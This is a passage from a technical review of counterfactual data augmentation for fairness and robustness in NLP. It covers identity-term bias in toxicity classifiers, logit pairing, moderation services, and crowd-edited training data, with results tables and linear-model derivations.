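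Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, address another drawback. Swapped sentences can be unlike the text a model was pretrained on, and fine-tuning on them can make the model worse at predicting ordinary language. Lu and colleagues found almost no such decline, but they trained a small model from scratch on originals and copies together, whereas fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model to a new and narrower set of texts. Liu and colleagues found that their augmented models scored higher than before on StereoSet's own measure of language ability, but they had trained the models on StereoSet sentences, so that measure was unlikely to reveal the problem.

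Parihar and colleagues first swap the gendered words in a collection of news commentary, then ask a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rephrase each swapped sentence with more context. They estimate how uncertain the smaller model is about the meaning of each result and discard the most uncertain ones, for instance the top 30%. They report that fine-tuning on the rest reduced gender bias on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs more than plain swapping did, and preserved the models' command of language. They tested five models, the largest of which was Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion parameters. Neither paper tried augmentation on a model with more than eight billion parameters, so it is unclear how the method would work on the far larger models that most people now use.

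## Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores online comments for how likely they are to be abusive, so that a website can hide the worst ones or send them to a moderator. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. Neither sentence is insulting, but "gay" appears often in the abusive comments that such classifiers learn from, so the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. A website that relied on these scores would remove harmless comments by or about gay people.

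The obvious fix is to swap identity terms and train on the altered copies, a method that worked fairly well for pronouns. Identity terms are harder to swap because there are dozens of them instead of a few pairs, and some are also used as insults.

### The counterfactual token fairness gap

Garg and colleagues start from a list of identity terms. For a comment $x$, let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of copies in which one term from the list replaces another, and let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score between 0 and 1. The counterfactual token fairness gap of the comment is the average difference in score between the comment and its copies:

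$$\text{gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{Unif}[\Phi(x)]}\,|f(x) - f(x')|.$$

A token is a unit of text as the model receives it, here usually a word. The gap for a data set is the average over all comments that contain a listed term. If "gay" and "straight" were the only terms on the list, the two sentences above would each have a gap of 0.96. This measure is much narrower than Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness, because it involves changing a word in a text rather than anything about a person.

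They compared three ways to shrink the gap. One replaces each identity term with the same placeholder before the comment reaches the classifier. This brings the gap to zero by construction, at least for the terms on the list. But "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ after the replacement, because "church" and "temple" remain. Another is augmentation, in which each copy keeps the original's label.

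The third, counterfactual logit pairing, changes the loss. A logit $g(x)$ is the raw number that the classifier converts into a score, $f(x) = \sigma(g(x))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{Unif}[\Phi(x)]}\,|g(x) - g(x')|.$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss $J$, which penalises wrong answers. The second penalises any difference between a comment's logit and its copy's. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second sum relative to the first. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training, while a large $\lambda$ penalises unequal outputs more heavily than some wrong ones. To save computation, the program draws one random copy per comment instead of averaging over all of them.

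The second sum does not include the label $y$, so developers can build the pairs from unlabelled text, according to TensorFlow's *Creating a custom Counterfactual Logit Pairing Dataset*, a tutorial for a software library that offers the method. The tutorial also recommends checking the edits. A rule that replaces the letters "man" with "woman" wherever they appear will turn "woman" into "wowoman".

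### What each remedy changed

Garg and colleagues trained small neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Of their 50 identity terms, they used 35 in training and held out 12 others and three two-word terms to test whether any improvement would carry over to terms not used in training. Each result is an average over ten training runs. They measured the gaps on comments from a different forum, where identity terms are more common, and on artificial sentences built from templates such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE". They used only texts of at most ten tokens because swapping identity terms is more likely to make sense in a short text.

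| Training | Non-toxic comments | Artificial non-toxic sentences | Non-toxic comments, held-out terms | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Terms hidden | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.004 |
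| Pairing on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.095 | 0.029 |

Augmentation reduced the gap by less than a tenth on non-toxic comments and widened it on the artificial sentences. Pairing with $\lambda = 5$ removed nearly all of the gap on both.

No method worked well on the held-out terms. The best one reduced the gap from 0.091 to 0.076, or by about a sixth, compared with 99% for the terms used in training. Hiding the training terms had almost no effect on the gap for held-out terms, and pairing only non-toxic comments widened it slightly. A near-zero gap therefore depends mostly on which terms the developers listed, and a group whose name they forgot gets little of the benefit.

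The scores for single sentences contain information that the gap leaves out. Each column below gives the scores for "Some people are" followed by a different word.

| Training | "gay" | "straight" | "Muslim" | "Christian" (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Terms hidden | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

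With the terms hidden, the first three sentences get equal scores, and the classifier flags all of them at the usual threshold of 0.5. This gives a perfect gap of zero, but the classifier now also removes "Some people are straight". Pairing equalises the scores too, but at a level where all the sentences pass, so the gap alone cannot distinguish the two outcomes.

### Why copies do less than a penalty

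Augmentation trains the classifier to label each text correctly but doesn't compare its outputs on a comment and its copy. Once both outputs are roughly right, the loss can fall little further. Suppose a non-toxic comment scores 0.02 and its copy scores 0.10 (invented numbers). The usual classification loss for a non-toxic text, $-\ln(1 - f)$, is about 0.02 for the comment and 0.11 for the copy, so improving both scores can reduce the total by at most 0.13. The logits are −3.9 and −2.2, and with $\lambda = 5$ the pairing penalty on their difference of 1.7 is about 8.5. This penalty falls by the same amount for each unit the difference shrinks, until the two logits are equal.

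A long list of terms also weakens augmentation. In the earlier example with two religions, one swapped copy of each comment balanced the data exactly. Suppose instead that there are 35 terms, each in 100 comments, and that 75 of the comments with "gay" are toxic, compared with 10 for each other term. If each comment gets one copy with a randomly chosen substitute, "gay" gains about 100 copies from comments about other groups, of which 10 are toxic. The toxic share for "gay" falls from 75% to 42.5%, while the share for "straight" rises only from 10% to 11%. The spurious link is weaker, but it still helps the classifier predict the labels. Removing it would take 34 copies of each comment, one for every possible substitute.

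Neither point explains why augmentation made results on the artificial sentences worse, and Garg and colleagues don't offer a reason. The network may be able to label the copy of a Wikipedia comment correctly from its many other words, so that training does little to change how it treats the identity term. In a four-word sentence, which has few other words, the prediction would depend mostly on that term.

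Pairing made the embeddings of the identity terms more alike. Their average cosine similarity was 0.25 in the ordinary model (1 would mean they all point in the same direction) and 0.87 after pairing with $\lambda = 5$. The network came close to treating all the training terms as one word, much as if they had been replaced with a placeholder, but it associated them less strongly with toxicity. A training term on its own scored 0.12 on average, while the placeholder scored 0.54. This would also explain the weak results on held-out terms, since those words never appear in the substituted pairs and nothing pulls their embeddings towards the rest.

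### Asymmetric counterfactuals

Treating identity terms as interchangeable is a mistake when swapping them changes the correct label. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Similarly, a comment that invokes a stereotype about one group may be hateful about that group but merely baffling about another. Forcing equal scores on these pairs makes the classifier worse at protecting the people the insult targets.

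They proposed applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments as a safeguard. They reasoned that most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, whereas a comment that is toxic because of the group it names usually stops being toxic when the name changes. The rule has exceptions, such as "black power" and "white power". More seriously, the safeguard didn't work. Pairing on non-toxic comments alone still cut the gap on toxic comments from 0.241 to 0.029, because the embeddings of the swapped words had converged and the network treated those words as nearly the same in every comment.

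Among test comments with identity terms, the paired model ($\lambda = 5$) misclassified 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model classified correctly. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. In 20 other cases the paired model was right and the ordinary model wrong, and none of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. Garg and colleagues conclude that asymmetry accounts for a large part of the paired model's loss in performance, which is fair, but it does not explain the other 56 of the 83 errors.

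Overall performance barely differed between the methods. The AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964. That test used ordinary Wikipedia comments, where identity terms are less common than in the forum data.

The losses were also uneven across identity terms. With $\lambda = 5$, the average difference between terms in the true positive rate, the share of toxic comments that the model catches, rose from 0.082 to 0.112, while the difference in the true negative rate fell from 0.084 to 0.041. By the standard of equalized odds, the model became fairer on harmless comments but less fair in protecting people from abuse. The mild penalty, $\lambda = 0.05$, reduced the two differences to 0.078 and 0.058 and halved the main gap. It seems the better choice unless equal scores on every pair matter most. Work on images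 has further explored how equality on pairs relates to equal error rates in general.

Later work tried to choose the pairs more carefully. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, used the language model GPT-2 to estimate the probability of each sentence before and after a swap, and applied the pairing penalty only if the swapped version was at least as probable. GPT-2 has learned common stereotypes, so it assigns a stereotyped sentence a lower probability once the group changes, and the filter drops that pair. GPT-2's bias therefore helps determine where the classifier may treat groups differently.

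On posts from the social network Gab, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' classifier kept its F1 at 73.3, while pairing on all swaps of non-hateful posts lowered it to 70.0. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, F1 rose from 78.5 to 82.0. The average logit difference on simple template sentences roughly halved on both datasets. To check the filter, the researchers themselves chose which of two swaps better preserved a post, and they agreed with GPT-2 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The spillover that Garg and colleagues had noticed seems to have recurred. The Gab model's logit difference also fell on stereotyped sentences, which the filter is meant to leave alone, from 2.22 to 0.75. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that groups are not interchangeable in such sentences.

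Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, generated pairs of texts with word lists, a rewriting model and GPT-3, then asked crowd workers whether the two versions in each pair deserved the same treatment from a toxicity classifier. The workers said they did for more than 75% of the pairs. Dorner and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict these judgements and used the pairs it accepted for logit pairing. One of their examples of a bad pair changes "white house" to "black house", where the word has nothing to do with race.

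### Several terms in one text

Real comments often refer to a group more than once. If a program changes only "Christian" in "She is a Christian, who visits Church", the new sentence may describe a Jew or a Hindu who visits church. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, changes the terms both one at a time and together. The combinations include terms for different attributes, so one copy may change both the religion and the gender.

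Lohia measures bias by the flip rate, the share of texts for which the classifier labels at least one flipped copy differently. These were the rates on a large set of online comments before and after retraining on the originals and flipped copies together.

| Copies used in retraining | Copies used in the test | Flip rate before | Flip rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term changed | One term changed | 3.13% | 2.75% |
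| Several terms changed | Several terms changed | 4.55% | 2.77% |
| Several terms changed | One term changed | 3.13% | 2.40% |

Changing several terms finds more flips partly because it makes more copies of each text, and a text counts if any of its copies flips. The last row is more informative because it uses the same single-term test for both kinds of retraining. Retraining on copies with several terms changed removed 23% of the flips, compared with 12% for retraining on single-term copies. Accuracy fell by a little over three points in both cases.

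Some of those flips may not be unfair. Lohia took many substitutes from a thesaurus's antonyms, so "god" becomes "devil" and "treated" becomes "mistreated". The multi-term version also takes words that an explanation method had marked as important to the verdict and replaces them with their opposites, so "polite" becomes "rude". The copy keeps the original's label, even though a toxicity classifier should react to "rude".

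The results of this work depend heavily on how complete the word list is, so Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, used word embeddings to find more pairs of terms. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, did without a list and gave a large language model instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In a comment about headscarves and Muslim women, the model replaced the headscarves, which a list of religions would have missed, with yarmulkes, and the women with Jewish men. But this also changed the gender, so a difference in score could come from either the religion or the gender. Fryer and colleagues had people check the copies and used them only for testing. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*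 (2025) uses a language model to rewrite Dutch posts in two ways. In one version the model generates its own substitutes, and in the other it takes them from a fixed list, which gives more control over what changes.

### Identity terms in newer moderation systems

General language models are increasingly replacing separate toxicity classifiers. Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, will shut down after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason.

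Commercial services still had this bias in 2024, when Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five of them, including Perspective and OpenAI's, for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). They swapped terms for minority groups with their majority counterparts in about 35,000 sentence pairs. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority term, a problem Garg and colleagues had found with the same word six years earlier. Terms for Latin Americans often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

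Hartmann and colleagues also found a case where swapping missed the problem. Google's service wrongly flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, but swapping out the terms that refer to Muslims barely changed its scores. They suspect the service was reacting to other words associated with the topic, such as "Islam".

Newer systems do much better on plainly friendly sentences. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1.3 million sentences built from templates and naming 125 groups. Five of the seven gave positive sentences without slurs average hate scores below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about white nationalists more than 0.99, and OpenAI's gave them 0.02. It is far from obvious that a fair system should score praise for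 all groups alike, since praise for white nationalists is a different message from praise for nurses.

By 2026, the clearer problem was hate that models miss. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models from Chinese developers on 421 template sentences, each written for seven groups with nothing else changed. For group $g$, they define the excess error as

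$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Big(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\Big),$$

where $T$ is the set of templates and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$, and 0 otherwise. It is the group's error rate minus the average for the other six groups on identical wording.

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 95%, but changing the group changed the verdict on 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than it missed the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Differences in false alarms mostly vanished once the wording was held constant. One model, for example, had wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, largely because the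 benchmark includes reclaimed slurs for that group and not for most others. Measuring the gap only on non-toxic comments, which Garg and colleagues concentrate on, would have revealed little wrong with these models.

The models also gave reasons for their decisions. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its stated reasons differed in this way in 22 of 30 templates where it missed hate against women. Wang and Song do not treat these reasons as faithful reports of how the models reached their decisions.

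Some of the pairs may not be equivalent. "That woman" is an ordinary way to point someone out, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity, so a reader could reasonably see a threat against "that trans person" as more about the group. This difference does not justify Hy4 also letting through "Women are just so sickening".

Wang and Song then added the benchmark's definition of hate speech, which names sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed more hate against immigrants, with the excess rising from 2.9 to 6.7 points. For 13 sentences that it had previously caught, its output now included the explanation that immigrants were not on the definition's list.

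## Human edits that change the correct label

Gender swaps teach a classifier which words to ignore, and edits that change the correct label can also teach it which words to use. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to make such edits for two tasks. The edits worked well for film reviews but poorly for pairs of sentences, and later researchers have tried to explain why.

### How the workers edited the texts

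For the first task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Kaushik and colleagues took reviews from IMDb. They left out the longest fifth, drew 2,500 of the rest at random, half of them positive, and gave each one to two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They asked the workers to make only the few edits needed for the opposite label to be correct, while keeping the review coherent. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the opinion had not changed or the text was spam. They then picked one accepted revision of each review at random, which left 2,440 pairs, 1,707 of them for training.

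Many workers replaced or added adjectives. Others turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic", put words such as "realistic" in sarcastic quotation marks, or raised a rating from 3 stars to 8.

Two workers revising the same review often changed different words. To measure agreement, Kaushik and colleagues divided the number of positions that both workers changed by the number that at least one of them changed. The average was 25.5%, about the same as if each worker had changed ten words and four of those were the same. Agreement fell from 41.6% on the shortest reviews to 16.2% on the longest. A long review expresses its opinion in many places, so there are many ways to reverse it, and one revision shows only some of the features that determine the label.

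The second task was natural language inference, in which a classifier predicts whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. Workers made four edited copies of each pair taken from SNLI, a large collection based on image captions. For each of the two other labels, they changed the hypothesis in one copy and the premise in another to fit that label. With a premise about students in a lecture hall, for example, the hypothesis "Students are indoors" became "Students are on the soccer field". Three other workers checked each new label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The training set had about 1,670 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones.

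Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence. They earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the study cost $10,778.14 in total.

### Accuracy on original and revised reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers, including a linear model that uses only word counts, a Bi-LSTM (a neural network that reads a text in both directions) and BERT. The table shows their percentage accuracy on original and revised test reviews, where guessing would score 50%.

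| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
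| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

After training on original reviews alone, the Bi-LSTM did little better than guessing on the revised ones. Training on both kinds raised its accuracy on the revised reviews to 92.0%, and it scored 81.5% on the originals (81.7% in the paper's introduction). Doubling the number of original reviews instead barely helped, and even 19,000 of them raised accuracy on the revised reviews to only 68.0%. BERT had much less to gain, perhaps because it was pretrained on a lot of other text in which the spurious links did not hold.

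The same pool of workers revised the training and test reviews, following the same instructions. High accuracy on the revised test reviews may therefore partly reflect a model having learned how these workers edit. Their edits do leave detectable patterns, since BERT distinguished original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy.

Texts from other sources are a better test. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on each of the two sets of 3,400 reviews and tested them on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Classifiers trained on the set with edits did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. The test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, so Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) balanced them in a follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, and tested four classifiers on each. Training with the edits raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons,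 by 1.7 to 10.2 percentage points. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.3% on Amazon reviews and from 84.3% to 86.6% on Yelp reviews.

For film reviews, the gain holds against an equal number of ordinary examples. It is less clear whether it holds against as many ordinary examples as the same money would buy, because an ordinary review usually comes with a star rating that provides the label for free, while a worker takes five minutes to revise one.

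Results for sentence pairs were more mixed from the start. BERT scored 73.5% on original test pairs after training on the full set of 8,300 original and edited pairs, compared with 77.8% after training on 8,300 unedited pairs. Training on the full set gave much better accuracy on test pairs with a revised premise (64.6% against 44.6%) and slightly better accuracy on those with a revised hypothesis (69.6% against 66.1%).

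The edits did weaken one well-known shortcut, which is to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. A Bi-LSTM trained on only the hypotheses from 8,300 ordinary pairs labeled 60.2% of test pairs correctly, even though the task makes no sense without the premise. When trained on the hypotheses from the edited set, it labeled 44.0% correctly, compared with about 35% for a classifier that always gives the most common label. Accuracy fell because each original hypothesis now appears with three different premises and a different label each time, so a model cannot infer the label from that hypothesis alone.

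### Word weights before and after

The clearest evidence that the edits make a classifier easier to explain comes from the linear model. It computes a score

$$s(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ measures how prominent word $j$ is in the review, $w_j$ is the weight that training gives the word, and $b$ is a constant. A positive score means a positive review. The weights are a complete explanation of the decision, since $w_j x_j$ is exactly what word $j$ contributed.

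A classifier trained only on the original reviews gave its largest positive weights to words such as "romantic", "will", "my", "has" and "especially", and its largest negative weights to words such as "horror", "own", "jesus", "script" and "minutes". A classifier trained only on the revised reviews also gave such words large weights. When a classifier was trained on both, words that express an opinion replaced them among those with the largest weights.

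A linear model's weights always show what it relies on, so they were as faithful before the edits as afterwards. The old weights correctly revealed that the model relied on bad reasons, and after training on the edits it relied on reasons that a person might give. A neural network has no such list of weights, so better training data would not by itself make an explanation of it accurate.

Kaushik and colleagues say that the irrelevant words lost their weight because workers never edited them. That cannot be quite right for "even", which they list as irrelevant. By their own count, it was among both the ten words that workers most often deleted and the ten they most often inserted when making a negative review positive. Its link with the label may have weakened because the insertions and deletions roughly balanced.

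### Noise in the edited words and in the rest

The follow-up paper offers a theory of why the edits help, and a test of it. Suppose a hidden factor $z$ influences two features, and only the first determines the label:

$$x_1 = z + u_1, \qquad x_2 = z + u_2, \qquad y = x_1 + u_y,$$

where $z$ and the $u$ terms are independent random quantities with variance 1. (The paper allows any coefficients; these are the simplest.) A linear model fitted by least squares gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of 0, even though $x_2$ is correlated with the label. But if the model sees $x_1$ only through random noise of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2. The spurious feature is now useful, because it helps the model guess what the true value of $x_1$ was. If equal noise is then added to $x_2$, the weights move to 0.625 and 0.125, so the model relies a little more on the right feature.

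Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data is in a similar position because it represents a text's meaning only imperfectly. If the words that workers edited correspond to $x_1$, replacing those words with random ones in the training data should reduce accuracy on other kinds of text. Replacing the remaining words should reduce it less, or even increase it. They tried this with 1,700 original film reviews and left the test reviews unchanged.

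| Classifier and test set | No words replaced | Edited words replaced | All other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, film reviews | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| Linear, Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 |
| Linear, Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| BERT, film reviews | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT, Amazon | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |

The linear classifier behaved as the theory predicts. When every unedited word was replaced, it got worse at film reviews and better at Amazon and Yelp reviews, even though unedited words far outnumber edited ones in a typical review. BERT's results fit the theory less well. Replacing a tenth of the unedited words raised its Yelp accuracy to 85.4%, but replacing all of them lowered it by more than 13 points. That may be because BERT reads words in context, and a few opinion words among random ones have little context left.

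For sentence pairs, replacing the unmarked words never helped much, and replacing all of them lowered BERT's score on text from other sources by about five points. Replacing the marked words lowered it by over 22. The comparison is not quite fair, because Kaushik and colleagues used only pairs with at least ten marked words, and marked words were the majority in many of those pairs.

They also repeated the film review experiment using words chosen by two automatic explanation methods instead of the human edits. One method uses attention, the weights that some networks place on words as they read. Replacing the words with high attention lowered the linear classifier's Yelp accuracy from 79.9% to 75.9%, and replacing the others lowered it to 74.4%, so the attended words seem to have mattered no more than the rest. The other method, saliency, measures how sensitive a network's output is to each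 word. Accuracy was 72.2% after replacing the words with high saliency and 78.6% after replacing the others, a weaker form of the predicted pattern.

This test checks whether the chosen words determine the correct label, so it does not measure faithfulness. A saliency score that correctly reported a network's reliance on "horror" would do badly on it because that word does not determine the correct label.

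### The same amount of ordinary data

Most of the evidence against human edits comes from sentence-pair tasks. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets: 8,300 original and edited pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 original pairs that workers had edited. They drew the ordinary set five times and trained 20 models for each set. They tested the models on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with sentences from ten sources.

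The edited set did better than the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than the ordinary set of the same size. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the edited set was less varied. Workers who change as little as possible mostly repeat the original text, and the edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

On most special tests of reasoning, models trained on the two sets also performed about equally. The exception was a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the correct answer, but it contains "not", and negative words in SNLI often appear in contradictions. Models trained on edited pairs did worse on this test than those trained on ordinary pairs. They also did worse than models trained on only the 1,700 originals, so adding 6,600 carefully checked examples had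 made the models less robust on this test.

Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if an edit takes about as long to write as a new example. They still recommend edits for testing, where experts can aim each one at a particular weakness.

### A linear model of incomplete edits

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) argue that edits teach a model only about the robust features that the workers happened to change, which could explain why edits help with one task and not the other. For example, if a premise describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza, a worker can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all the workers change the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels. It then looks as useless as a spurious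 feature, even though it can determine the label in other examples.

They make the argument exact with a simple model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each example has robust features $x_r$ and spurious features $x_s$:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I).$$

The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ describe how the features shift with the label, and both have length 1. The two kinds of feature are equally informative in the training data, but $x_s$ may no longer be linked to $y$ in new data.

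The classifier is a vector of weights fitted by least squares. With unlimited data these weights are $w = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[xy]$. Writing $\mu = (\mu_r, \mu_s)$, we have $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = I + \mu\mu^\top$ and $\mathbb{E}[xy] = \mu$, so

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lVert\mu\rVert^2} = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\mu_r,\ \tfrac{1}{3}\mu_s\right).$$

The classifier relies on both kinds of feature equally. A robust classifier, fitted to $x_r$ alone, would have the weights $w_{\text{inv}} = (\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_r, 0)$.

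**Complete edits.** For each example, an editor subtracts $2y\mu_r$ from the robust features, which moves them to where the other class lies, and flips the label. The spurious features stay as they were. In the copies, the robust features agree with the new label and the spurious features disagree with it. Averaged over originals and copies,

$$\mathbb{E}[x_s y] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_s - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_s = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_r x_s^\top] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_r\mu_s^\top - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_r\mu_s^\top = 0.$$

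The spurious features are now uncorrelated with the label and with the robust features, so least squares gives them no weight and recovers exactly $w_{\text{inv}}$. The editor did not need to know what the spurious features were.

**Incomplete edits.** Now suppose the robust features consist of $x_1$, which the editor changes, and $x_2$, which the editor leaves alone, with means $y\mu_1$ and $y\mu_2$. The calculation for $x_s$ applies word for word to $x_2$, so $x_2$ also gets zero weight:

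$$w_{\text{inc}} = \left(\frac{\mu_1}{1+a},\ 0,\ 0\right), \qquad a = \lVert\mu_1\rVert^2.$$

The number $a$ is the share of the robust signal that the edits cover, and the unedited features hold the remaining $1-a$.

Joshi and He then ask when this is worse than no edits at all. They measure error as the average squared difference from the robust classifier's output, on test data where $x_s$ is pure noise. If $d = w_{\text{inv}} - w$ is the difference in weights, and $d_r$ is its robust part, the error is

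$$\ell(w) = \lVert d\rVert^2 + (\mu_r \cdot d_r)^2.$$

Without edits, $d = (\tfrac{1}{6}\mu_r, -\tfrac{1}{3}\mu_s)$, and the error is $\tfrac{1}{36} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{36} = \tfrac{1}{6}$. With incomplete edits,

$$d = \left(-\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}\,\mu_1,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2,\ 0\right),$$

$$\ell(w_{\text{inc}}) = \frac{a(1-a)^2}{4(1+a)^2} + \frac{1-a}{4} + \frac{(1-a)^2}{4(1+a)^2} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

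This is larger than $\tfrac{1}{6}$ when $3(1-a) > 1+a$, that is, when $a < 0.5$, so incomplete edits do harm if they cover less than half of the robust signal.

The paper mistakenly gives a different threshold, $(1+\sqrt{13})/6 \approx 0.767$. The proof in its appendix treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the test data. Both shift with the label, so $\mathbb{E}[x_2 x_1^\top] = \mu_2\mu_1^\top$, and including this term gives a threshold of 0.5. The argument still holds, but edits must be considerably narrower than the paper says before they backfire.

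The threshold also depends on how badly the spurious link fails in the new data. If the link reverses instead of disappearing, so that $x_s$ has mean $-y\mu_s$, the classifier trained without edits has an error of $\tfrac{7}{18}$. The classifier trained with edits has the same error as before because it ignores $x_s$. Incomplete edits are then harmful only if $a$ is below $\tfrac{1}{8}$. Narrow edits can therefore help when spurious links reverse but hurt when they only weaken. This might partly explain why film reviews and sentence pairs gave different results, though nobody has measured $a$ for real text and it is hard to see how one would.

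### Transfer from one kind of edit to another

To check the idea on real edits, Joshi and He sorted the workers' changes to sentence pairs by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type, then tested it on every type. The baseline model was trained on 1,400 original pairs. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number or quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
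|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word replacements improved accuracy on word replacements but lowered it on all five other types of edit. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on changed negations by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements carried over better to the other types, which Joshi and He attribute to phrase replacement being a broad category that overlaps with them.

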